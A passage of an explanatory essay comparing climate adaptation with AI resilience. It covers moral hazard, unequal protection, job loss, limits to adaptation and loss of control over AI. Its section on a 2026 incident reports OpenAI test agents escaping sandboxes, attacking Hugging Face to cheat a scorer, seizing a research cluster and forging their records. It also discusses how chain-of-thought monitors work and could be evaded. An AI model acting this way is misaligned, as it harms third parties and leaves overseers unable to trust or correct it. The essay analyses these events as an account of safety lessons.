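- Agencies fitted adaptation into development plans they already had.
- Few people asked what success would mean, or for whom.

A follow-up report by the same group adds that evaluators tend to focus more on how efficiently staff carried out a project than on whether it made anyone safer (Lambrou, in *Putting 'vulnerable groups' at the centre of adaptation interventions*). AI resilience programmes could easily repeat this mistake by counting the clinics that received a security tool instead of the break-ins it prevented.

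Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this review, because the researchers started with projects they already knew and looked for more through keyword searches and reference lists. Reckien's group drew on a much larger collection of studies and found a small net benefit. Many projects may do neither good nor harm as adaptation. In *The Debate*, Schipper, Tanner and colleagues cite a review of 5,200 projects that donors had labelled as adaptation, 66 percent of which had no discernible adaptation component.

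### Does the promise of adaptation weaken prevention?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when something else will limit the damage. In climate policy, the worry is that voters and governments will do less to cut emissions if they expect adaptation to cope with the results. That expectation alone could do harm, even if every sea wall worked perfectly or nobody ever built one.

Schipper, Tanner and colleagues recall that people used to see adaptation as a possible distraction from cutting emissions, and this worry shaped climate policy for years. The anthropologist Peter Sutoris argued in Undark in 2025 that the distraction is real, and that leaders of rich countries came to treat climate change as something to manage instead of prevent. He offers no data on what those leaders would have done if adaptation had never come up, and they might have cut emissions just as slowly.

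Experiments on public opinion mostly fail to find that learning about adaptation reduces support for mitigation. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, found little sign of this moral hazard. Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, found the opposite effect. Perhaps thinking about floods in one's own town makes the danger feel more real.

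Studies of how people respond to proposals for reversing warming by technical means have had more mixed results. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) surveyed 984 American adults for *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*. Reading about some ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly lowered support for cutting emissions. But Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found that learning about a more drastic idea, cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, did not make people do less about their own emissions. Moral hazard may therefore depend on whether a technology sounds like a solution or a desperate measure. If so, "AI will protect us from AI" is probably the riskier kind of message, because it sounds like a solution.

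These experiments measure how individuals respond soon after reading something. They provide little evidence about lobbyists, who can use the promise of adaptation to argue against a law whatever the public thinks, or about finance ministries that have to choose between two budgets.

Less prevention isn't always a mistake, either. Moral hazard becomes dangerous when a government overestimates its capacity to adapt. Suppose a government expects new defences to halve the harm from each cyberattack, and relaxes its restrictions on AI until the number of attacks doubles. If the defences work as expected, total harm stays the same and people have freer use of AI. If they reduce the harm from each attack by only a fifth, total harm rises by 60 percent.

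It is unclear whether anyone has run a comparable experiment on AI. Researchers could easily design one in which they tell half the participants about AI tools that repair software or detect new viruses, then ask everyone whether governments should test or delay powerful models. The same experiment would be harder to run, but more useful, with legislators and with the staff who decide whether to release a model.

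Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers consult resilience assessments before releasing a model. This could also make moral hazard part of official procedure, even if public opinion did not change. To limit the danger, developers could relax a safeguard only after drills had shown that the defence worked, and restore the safeguard if a later drill failed. That would not help with models whose weights are already public.

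## Who is protected and who is left out?

A drill can show that a defence works at the hospitals that have it, but many people depend on hospitals without it. The argument for speed is usually about total or average harm, and both can fall while some people become much less safe.

Suppose a town has 40 rich residents and 60 poor ones, and fraud costs each resident 5 percent of their income a year. AI then improves the criminals' tools and the defences available to banks, but only the banks that serve rich customers install the new ones.

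| | Rich residents (40) | Poor residents (60) | Average weighted by income | Average weighted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $90,000 | $15,000 | | |
| Share lost before | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share lost after | 2% | 8% | 3.2% | 5.6% |

The town used to lose $225,000 a year and now loses $144,000, so its total losses have fallen by more than a third. Rich residents earn 80 percent of the income, so an average weighted by income mostly reflects their losses. If every resident counts equally, the average share of income lost has gone up.

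Counting people equally can still hide large losses among the poor. If only 20 of the 100 residents were poor, the average loss per person would also fall to 3.2 percent, but those 20 would still lose 8 percent of their income. Reporting each group separately is the only reliable way to show such losses.

### Who gets the money for climate adaptation

The United Nations Environment Programme estimates in its 2026 Adaptation Gap Report that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt to climate change. Rich countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, roughly a tenth of the estimated need and only $1 billion more than the year before, according to Global Issues' *The world is not ready* (2026).

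Governments agreed in 2025 to aim to triple climate adaptation funding by 2035. That would provide $85 billion to $120 billion a year, or 20 to 29 percent of the need after inflation. Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) also puts the need at $420 billion a year, about equal to $305 billion after eleven years of 3 percent inflation.

The gap overstates how much adaptation will go undone, because it leaves out what developing countries spend themselves. allAfrica (2026) reports that private investors could close 15 to 20 percent of the gap, but much of their money goes to private needs or ultimately comes from the developing countries.

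Donors favour the most exposed countries. According to Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* (2025), which covers the previous edition of the UNEP report, the least developed countries and small island states together received about $11.6 billion a year in 2022–23. This was a little under a quarter of their estimated need, while developing countries as a whole received about 8 percent of theirs. But it came to only $9 a person in the least developed countries. Loans and other debt made up 58 percent of all international adaptation finance, so a country that borrows to build a sea wall may have less to spend after the next storm.

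The poorest countries are also the least represented in the data on adaptation. By August 2025, only 14 percent of the least developed countries had sent the United Nations a detailed account of climate impacts and adaptation. UNEP suggests that writing these reports is most burdensome for the countries with the least capacity. A global review of adaptation therefore relies mostly on countries with the capacity to report.

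### Who decides which people benefit

Money that reaches a poor country may still not reach its poorest people. The projects that Eriksen and colleagues reviewed often relied on well-connected insiders, and in Nepal, India and Tanzania wealthier and more influential residents monopolised the benefits. Some projects required participants to contribute land, labour or materials, which the poorest didn't have. After a disaster in northern Colombia, officials used a national registry to choose who would get new housing. Many of the most vulnerable people had never managed to register, so they got none, and more of them moved away.

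*The political economy of the social constraints to adaptation* (Jarillo and Barnett, 2024) distinguishes people who could adapt but don't want to from people who want to but can't. The first group includes people who refuse to drink recycled water. The second includes a woman whose violent partner keeps her from banks and clinics, and a farmer whose market has closed because of war. Information campaigns may persuade the first group but do little for the second.

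Jarillo and Barnett also dispute that adaptation is too expensive. They cite an estimate that global spending on cutting emissions and on adaptation are each at most a fifth of fossil fuel subsidies, so the shortage of money reflects how governments choose to spend. Their argument implies that prevention is more valuable to people who can't yet adapt, because cutting emissions gives them time to overcome the obstacles. A household that has already raised its house above the flood level gains less from the extra time.

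Safer land can also attract richer buyers. Little Haiti, a poor district of Miami, stands on higher ground away from the coast, and developers now want to build there. Fisher (*Why we need to get smarter about adaptation*, 2025) mentions a couple who received repeated offers of more than $500,000 for their home but had nowhere else to go. Many of their neighbours rent, so rising prices could force them out without any such payment. Miami would still score well on the planning measures that Fisher helped develop.

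### Countries that receive the model without the defences

AI spreads across borders much faster than the ability to defend against it. Suppose the United States became good at withstanding AI-assisted attacks, and its government let companies release more capable models with fewer safeguards. People in Malawi could use those models within days, and criminals anywhere could use them against Malawi. Some supporters of resilience therefore argue that defences in the countries that develop advanced AI do not justify releasing it carelessly.

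Their case depends on how hard it is to build the foundations of resilience quickly. A country needs technical staff to notice an attack, engineers to restart the power grid, hospitals with spare beds, and officials whom the public trusts. It also helps to have a contact at the AI company, which a new government facing a flood of fabricated videos in dozens of local languages may lack.

Weak defences can also hold back development. If criminals empty accounts faster than a local digital bank can secure them, customers will go back to cash. A foreign company may later sell the country a protected system, but the country would then depend on that company for its banking.

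In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry and disrupted tax collection and customs, even though the country has fairly strong institutions. The president declared a national emergency in May, and the United States announced $25 million in cybersecurity aid the following March. The attackers did this without today's AI, and most developing countries have less money and fewer specialists than Costa Rica.

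The best reply is that AI also gives poorer countries cheap tools. A ministry that can't hire a security engineer can ask a model to check its settings, and repairs to open-source software are free to download. Withholding a model would deny people these benefits, along with medical advice and teaching in their own language. Developing countries also vary widely. India has a large software industry and could use such tools immediately, while places with few computers may have little for an attacker to disrupt.

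Countries have also built good protection without first becoming rich. The 1970 cyclone killed hundreds of thousands of people in Bangladesh, while the comparably strong Cyclone Sidr killed fewer than 5,000 there in 2007. Forecasts and radio warnings were cheap, but they worked because Bangladesh had spent decades building shelters and training tens of thousands of volunteers to go door to door.

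AI tools are like the forecasts in this example, and countries would still need something like the shelters and volunteers. In the earlier timing example, a society that needed 16 months for the work AI cannot shorten was exposed for 9 months. A country that needs 40 months for that work would be exposed for 33. Even if free AI tools eliminated the other 8 months of work, the country would still be exposed for 25.

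So the reply is a good reason to share defensive tools, but a weak reason to release dangerous capabilities early. It would be unreasonable to hold back every model until the least prepared country was ready, since that could take decades. But while developers run a model on their own servers, they could restrict its most dangerous uses everywhere and give hospitals and banks in poorer countries the same early access that large American companies receive. They lose these options once the weights are public, so a resilience assessment of one country, like the trial in Australia, can't justify publishing the weights.

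### Hospitals, schools and water companies

Similar gaps exist inside rich countries. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 had broken basic legal requirements, which include assessing their risks and planning for emergencies. Some still used default passwords. The agency may have inspected systems it already suspected, so the national figure could be lower.

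Politics has slowed efforts to protect water systems from cyberattacks. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two water industry groups sued, partly because of the cost to small utilities, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October. The objection about cost was reasonable, but those utilities' customers still lack the protection.

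Schools have shown that they want better defences than they can pay for. When the US Federal Communications Commission offered schools and libraries $200 million for cybersecurity over three years, they applied for $3.7 billion, over 18 times the money available. Countries asked the United Nations' new fund for climate losses for $2.8 billion in its first round, allAfrica reports, about 8 times the $342 million it had to give. Applicants may ask for more than they expect to get, but requests this large suggest that they don't lack interest in protection.

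Hospitals with good security can suffer when their neighbours' security is weak. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long ransomware attack on a nearby hospital group. Ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose by about 35 percent, and patients waited longer. Rich hospitals therefore have a selfish reason to help poor ones. Rich countries do too, though they can ignore a distant country's collapse more easily than a hospital can ignore extra ambulances.

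### Which workers could cope with losing their jobs

Job loss is another harm that can fall on people who see few of AI's benefits. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, ranked 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the American workforce, by how well their workers could manage a change of job. They used four measures:

- Savings that workers can spend quickly, which excludes homes, businesses and cars. Savings let people look longer for a suitable job.
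- The similarity of workers' skills to those in other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or growing.
- The density of jobs in the places where they work.
- The share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score. One study found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

Each measure becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations between an occupation and the average. Manning and Aguirre then average the four scores with equal weights and rank the results:

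$$\text{capacity} = \text{percentile rank of } \frac{z_{\text{savings}} + z_{\text{skills}} + z_{\text{density}} - z_{\text{age 55+}}}{4}$$

They compare this with exposure, which depends on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with. High exposure doesn't mean a job will disappear, since AI may make the worker more productive instead.

The workers most exposed to AI are better able to adapt than average, mainly because many have well-paid professional jobs and more savings. Of the roughly 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity, compared with the 9.3 million or so expected if exposure and capacity were unrelated.

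Most of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers are in three occupations: 2.5 million are office clerks, 1.7 million are general secretaries and administrative assistants, and 0.8 million are medical secretaries. Women make up 86 percent of the group, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Web designers' jobs are somewhat more exposed to AI than secretaries' jobs (68 percent against 59 percent), but web designers rank at the top in capacity to adapt, while secretaries are at the 14th percentile.

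This result is less reassuring than it may seem because it ranks workers' capacity relative to one another. Half of all workers are above the median by definition, whether or not their savings would last until they found another job. If AI made everyone's skills less useful in other jobs, the ranking might hardly change. Manning and Aguirre warn that their evidence comes from past job losses, and that child care work could become harder to find too if displaced clerks all moved into it. Occupational averages also don't show which individuals are worse off than their peers, such as a web designer with no savings.

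### Places that recovered and workers who didn't

Trade with China was an earlier economic shock whose effects on workers are documented. Imports grew quickly in the 2000s and made many goods cheaper for Americans. *The China shock*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, describes how the harm fell mainly on places whose factories made competing products.

*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used official registers from 2000 to 2019 to follow workers as well as places. After 2010, the affected places gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. Young adults and immigrants took almost all of the additional jobs. Few former factory workers moved into the new industries. Most stayed in the labour market and in the same towns, but did not fully recover their lost earnings.

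For example, a town might lose 1,000 factory jobs and gain 1,100 in hospitals and restaurants. Its employment figures would show a full recovery even if none of the factory workers had a hospital job. Even the affected places recovered only in total employment, since the share of residents with jobs stayed low. The 2026 version of *Places versus People* cites studies that found little net migration away from these places, though economists might have expected workers to leave for better opportunities.

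Job losses from AI may be less geographically concentrated than those from imports. Manning and Aguirre estimate that highly exposed workers with low capacity to adapt make up between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of the workforce in 90 percent of American urban areas. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. A secretary who loses a job in a healthy local economy has a better chance of finding another than a factory worker whose whole town is declining. But scattered losses are also easier for politicians to overlook, and AI could spread through offices faster than imports grew.

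### AI and jobs in late 2026

So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, though HRD America reported that hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk by 6,000. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss more than a million people a month. The count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, and it would miss any companies that quietly stopped hiring because of AI.

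Goldman Sachs also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. The two figures measure different things, but anyone who subtracted one from the other would conclude that AI had helped American workers, and would miss that an electrician's new job in Texas does little for a customer service agent who loses work in Ohio.

The early losses don't closely match the capacity ranking either. Goldman Sachs sees AI weighing on marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but marketing managers and web designers rank at the top for capacity. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that used payroll records to find that employment in highly exposed occupations fell more for young workers. However, Manning and Aguirre's measure treats age as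 a weakness only for workers over 55.

Places hit by the China shock recovered largely because young people found first jobs in growing industries. If AI reduces the number of entry-level jobs, older workers may keep their jobs for a while, but local recovery could be weaker than it was after the China shock. The evidence that AI is reducing entry-level jobs is still thin, since employers also cut junior hiring when interest rates rise or when they have previously hired too many people.

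### Accepting a risk on someone else's behalf

Any company that releases a risky model exposes people to that risk without asking them. Drivers and factory owners do the same, so this alone doesn't make the release wrong. Most people tolerate the risks of traffic because they also travel and can expect to gain overall. This justification fails when one group gets the benefits and protection while another gets most of the harm.

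Suppose an AI release would bring each of 100 million people in a rich country $300 of benefits and $50 of expected harm, and each of 50 million people in a poor country $20 of benefits and $60 of expected harm. The rich country would gain a net $25 billion and the poor country would lose $2 billion. Many economists would call this a potential improvement, because the winners could pay the losers $40 each and keep 92 percent of their gain. This test, known as the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, doesn't require the winners to actually pay.

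Climate finance gives little reason to assume that they would. Victims may also have to prove what caused their losses. Fisher recalls that when the Maldives wanted to protect a harbour from erosion, an international organisation asked for proof that climate change had caused it. A clinic would have at least as much trouble proving that a hacker had used a particular AI model.

Paying for defences before the release would avoid both problems. In the example, the rich country could spend the $2 billion on security for the poor country's hospitals and banks. If this cut the expected harm from $60 to less than $20 a person, everyone could expect to gain, and the poor country would have good reason to agree.

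A country's government might be a poor judge of what its citizens would accept. A finance minister may welcome AI for the tax revenue while clerks and hospital patients bear the risk. But if every affected country had a veto, a single government could deny everyone else a model that helps cure diseases, without the consent of the people who would have benefited.

Consent is easier to obtain for some uses of AI than for others. A clinic can refuse to buy an AI scheduling system, and its patients can complain if the system works badly, but the clinic can't refuse an attack by a criminal who uses AI. A developer therefore can't treat people's silence as agreement to the risk of misuse, and governments that want to permit a risky release have a stronger duty to consult the people it endangers and to protect them first.

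## Which harms can adaptation not undo?

Paying for defences before a risky release helps only if those defences can keep the harm tolerable. In climate research, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report defines a limit to adaptation as the point at which an actor's objectives, or the needs of a system, "cannot be secured from intolerable risks through adaptive action". A limit is soft if people can't adapt now but may be able to later, for example when they get a loan or somebody breeds a better crop. A limit is hard if no further adaptation is possible.

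Because the definition centres on actors, two people who face the same danger can have different limits. When a coral reef dies, islanders who wanted to keep it have reached a limit, but a fishing family that mainly wants an income has not, as long as it can find other work.

### A reef and a coffee farm

Coral reefs are probably the clearest case of a hard limit to adaptation. Corals get most of their food from algae that live in their tissue. When the sea stays too warm for several weeks, corals expel the algae, turn white and may starve. Even fast-growing corals need 10 to 15 years to recover from severe bleaching. In the early 1980s a typical reef had 25 to 30 years between severe bleachings, but by 2016 it had about six. The IPCC's 2018 special report projected that 70 to 90 percent of warm-water reefs would disappear at 1.5°C of warming and over 99 percent at 2°C. People can breed hardier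 corals or shade a small reef, but nobody knows how to do either for a whole ocean.

Coffee farmers in Central America ran into a soft limit in 2012 and 2013, when the weather helped a fungal disease called leaf rust spread through their farms. Plant breeders already had resistant varieties, but a new coffee tree takes about three years to bear fruit, and a family without savings can't wait that long for a harvest. Credit would have removed the limit. But a soft limit can still cause permanent harm, because if the family has already sold its land to buy food, a loan that arrives a year later doesn't bring the farm back.

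Soft limits seem to be much more common than hard ones. A 2021 review of 1,682 studies of climate adaptation found that 1,239 discussed obstacles to adapting. Of these, 78 percent described soft limits, which people could in principle overcome, 21 percent described a mixture, and 1 percent described hard limits, which nobody could overcome. Problems with government and policy came up most often, in about 54 percent of studies on average, followed by lack of money at 49 percent. Physical obstacles came up in 13 percent and biological ones in 10 percent.

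Studies of small islands and of Central and South America were the most likely to report both soft and hard limits to adaptation. Of all the studies, 86 percent concerned individuals and households. Some households had already reached limits and were losing income and property, which left them less able to cope with the next shock.

The review can't show how many limits people have reached, because its coders did not record whether the remaining risks were intolerable. Only nine studies gave details such as how much change would lead to a limit. Still, if weak government and lack of money are the usual obstacles, better technology will often fail to get people past the limit.

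### What a society needs in order to learn from failure

People can learn a great deal from some failures that do almost no harm. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its factory-set passwords, and other utilities can now do the same.

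Learning of this kind requires a society to survive its failures, to have enough time to improve its defences before the next one, and to keep the institutions that do the improving. Suppose a society needs n serious failures to learn how to manage a technology, and each has a chance q of being unrecoverable. Then

$$\text{chance of surviving long enough to learn} = (1-q)^n$$

If each failure has a 1 percent chance of destroying a society, the society has a 95 percent chance of surviving five failures. If each has a 20 percent chance, the chance of surviving all five falls to 33 percent. Learning quickly helps because it reduces the number of failures, but a society can only learn from a failure it survives.

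Some harms recur too quickly for recovery. Coral reefs, for example, now tend to bleach again before they have recovered from the last bleaching. Harms can also weaken the institutions needed to respond to them. By May 2015, Ebola had killed about 8 percent of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives, leaving fewer people to fight the next outbreak.

### A very large biological attack

Toner thinks a single AI-assisted attack could kill thousands or millions of people, possibly more. Adaptation can't undo those deaths, but society as a whole would very probably survive an attack of that size. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed around 50 million people, and governments kept working.

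Adaptation is more likely to fail because time runs out. If infections double every three days, a thousand cases become a million in a month, while the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but if the disease is deadly enough, the people who stay at home could include those who run power stations and hospitals. A society could then lose the institutions it needs to recover. An attacker who released several viruses at once would make this more likely.

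The best counterargument is that some defences don't depend on learning from the first attack. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If masks, clean indoor air and isolation together cut transmission by 70 percent, that number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks, even if nobody has identified the virus. Toner's suggestions include a universal flu vaccine, factories that can rapidly increase production, and better disease monitoring, though she offers them as a sketch and says she isn't a biosecurity expert.

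This is a good reason to think adaptation can cope with many biological attacks, but only if the equipment is good enough and in place on the first day. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, a 60 percent cut in transmission would still leave each infecting 1.2, so the outbreak would keep growing. If each would otherwise infect eight, the cut has to exceed 87.5 percent to stop the growth. Natural diseases are only a limited guide to how bad a deliberately designed one could be.

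### Loss of control over AI systems

Toner leaves loss of control out of her case for adaptation because people have no experience with machines smarter than themselves. People have usually adapted when new technology gave criminals and terrorists more powerful tools, but she is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would work for loss of control.

Survivability is the condition most likely to fail. Unlike a flood, which doesn't interfere with people building a better levee, an AI system pursuing its own goals might have reason to prevent its operators from correcting it. If it succeeded, people would have no further chance to adapt.

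Bernardi and colleagues, by contrast, use loss of control as one of their three main examples of adaptation. In their example, institutions delegate high-stakes decisions to AI that nobody can oversee. The table shows what their proposed measures would do, and the last column adds what each would need to work.

| Measure | What it would do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on automation | Keep AI out of some important roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs | Tests that an untrustworthy system can't pass |
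| Human approval | Have a person approve certain decisions, as a 2023 US Senate bill proposed for nuclear launches | A person who understands the decision and has time to refuse |
| Audits and protection for whistleblowers | Check decisions before anyone acts on them, and let staff report problems safely | Auditors who can judge the work without relying on the same AI |
| Removal from office | Let a government agency take power away from a harmful AI decision-maker, as antitrust agencies act against companies | An AI that can't resist, and staff who can take over |
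| Shared incident reports | Let institutions spot a pattern that none of them could see alone | Failures mild enough to report and study |

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "loss of control". Toner is talking about AI takeover, whereas the measures in the table mostly suit a government or company that has delegated too much. People do have experience with delegation, because they have long used audits and rules to supervise officials whose work they don't fully understand. An agency that relies on a bad but obedient AI system can switch it off and hire people.

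The two meanings overlap in the most extreme case. Bernardi and colleagues warn that if AI decision-makers have goals incompatible with human ones, loss of control could be an existential catastrophe. To remove such a system from office, people would need the control they had already lost. The paper presents its measures as illustrations and doesn't claim to show how well they would work, so it gives little reason to doubt Toner's judgment about takeover.

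A better counterargument is that loss of control may come in degrees. Early systems that misbehave may do so clumsily, while people still own the data centres and can cut the power. Developers could then learn from small failures before any system could cause a large one. This works only if the small failures come first and developers notice them.

### A gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose influence without any AI system disobeying. Bernardi and colleagues describe how institutions may adopt AI decision-makers that seem cheaper or better than people. The work then becomes too complex for people to check, so the institutions start relying on AI auditors too. Some researchers call the wider process gradual disempowerment. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, citizens could keep their votes and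 still lose much of their bargaining power.

Institutions that give their decisions to AI might survive in name but stop responding to people. There might be no obvious failure to learn from, because each step could improve the service. Suppose a benefits office with 100 experienced caseworkers lets AI make its decisions and stops replacing caseworkers who leave. In the first year, it could easily reverse the change. If 15 percent of the remaining caseworkers leave each year, only about 20 would be left after ten years, and the office might have no practical way back, even though nobody decided to make the change permanent.

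The damage can also spread beyond the institution that adopted AI. Bernardi and colleagues warn that major disruption of the labour market could lead to mass dissatisfaction and instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

The best reply is that a slow process leaves time for voters and courts to respond. The US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, about 40 years after the company's founding. Evidence from oil-producing countries also suggests that existing institutions matter. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less democratic, though researchers dispute how much of this is caused by oil. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one.

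This reply is fairly strong if the change takes decades, but weaker if AI progress compresses it into a few years. It also assumes that people can judge for themselves whether institutions still serve them. The judges who broke up Standard Oil, for example, could decide the case without relying on the company's own analysis.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that were stuck found ways to reach the internet and turned a system for installing software into a message board.

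Two nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, sent three researchers to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. They already had a way to generate the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they didn't need the attack to cheat.

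| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents during training | Nothing yet |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw the messages and the internet access |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software system until it crashed | A security team began repairs that also wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know its significance |
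| 8–13 July | Rebuilt the board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to Hugging Face |

The victim, Hugging Face, therefore noticed the attack before the company whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits Hugging Face's own AI with much of the detection and analysis. The intruders had accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts.

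Safeguards against misuse hindered the defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's models to help fight the attack, but they refused much of the work, so the company switched to an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. This supports giving trusted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, as Project Glasswing does.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, moved staff to safety work and built stronger isolation for its experiments. It also expanded its use of AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). When a monitor raises a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. New training rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible.

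These changes take computing power and time. The extra monitoring uses about 20 percent more computing (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. By November the company was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

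OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do worse on a different kind of incident. The outside investigators also did not check the new safeguards. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded safeguards and planned fixes, and concentrated on a single week in July.

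### A survivable warning, or a lucky one

On the optimistic reading, this was a useful failure. It did limited damage, the victim's defences worked, and OpenAI announced major changes within about five weeks of its first alert. The agents also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In later tests, ChatGPT's normal instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Some agents refused to take part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents thought about altering their records, they aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

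Pessimists expect future failures to be more severe. At a Senate hearing in September, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called recent incidents warning shots and said, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects that if companies automate AI research, they will have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) argues that people would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening. He puts the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent.

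The investigation already depended on AI. The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records created by the agents under investigation. The investigators found only small, obvious test forgeries, but they could not rule out that they had missed more convincing ones.

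Future agents may also leave less readable evidence, which could weaken OpenAI's main new safeguard because it relies on reading a model's reasoning. When a senator asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people couldn't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model whose reasoning was not entirely in English or fully understandable.

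The incident is good evidence that a company can change quickly after a public failure, but much weaker evidence that companies act on early warnings, since almost eight weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the alert that led OpenAI to the agents. The damage stayed small partly because the agents were working toward a better test score. OpenAI's defences had not stopped them from gaining control of one of its research clusters.

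If failures become more dangerous as AI improves, recovering from early ones is weak evidence that people can recover from later ones. Suppose the first serious failure has a 1 percent chance of being unrecoverable, and this chance doubles with each failure. The chance of recovering from all of the first five is then 72 percent, compared with 95 percent if the risk stayed at 1 percent per failure. Faster progress might also bring later failures before people have finished responding to earlier ones.

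Senators at the hearing disagreed about slowing AI development. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents operate unchecked.

Companies can also learn more from incidents that do little or no damage. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Senator Andy Kim worries that many incidents never become public. Even a complete log would help only if it reached the people who could stop a test, which did not happen at OpenAI between May and July.

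## When can resilience replace prevention?

Most harms can be only partly repaired. After a cyberattack on a hospital, an insurer can cover the financial losses, but nobody can bring back any patients who died. Once good defences exist, how much prevention is still worth paying for depends largely on the harm that can't be repaired.

Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972) gave economists the standard way to think about this. It distinguishes self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of the later research, gives window bars as an example of self-protection and sprinklers as an example of self-insurance. Many measures do both; good brakes, for example, make a crash less likely and less severe.

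### What prevention is worth once defences exist

Let p be the chance that somebody attempts an attack with a dangerous AI capability, m the spending on prevention and a the spending on adaptation. Expected loss is then

$$E = p(m)\,[L(a) + U]$$

L(a) is the part of the loss that adaptation can reduce, and U is the part that it can't. Even a patch that stops an attack completely counts here as lowering L, because the attacker still has the capability and tries to use it. U includes many of the things that have no perfect substitute on any market, such as lives and health. The economists Cook and Graham call these irreplaceable commodities.

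The value of a little more prevention is the fall in p multiplied by everything still at stake:

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial m} = -p'(m)\,[L(a) + U] \;\ge\; -p'(m)\,U$$

Better defences reduce L and so make prevention less valuable, which makes the two substitutes in the economic sense. But the value of prevention never falls below the part that comes from U.

Suppose a loss of 100 has a 10 percent chance, and prevention would halve that chance. Suppose also that defences remove 80 percent of the part of the loss that adaptation can reduce.

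| | 90 of the 100 is adaptable | 20 of the 100 is adaptable |
|---|---|---|
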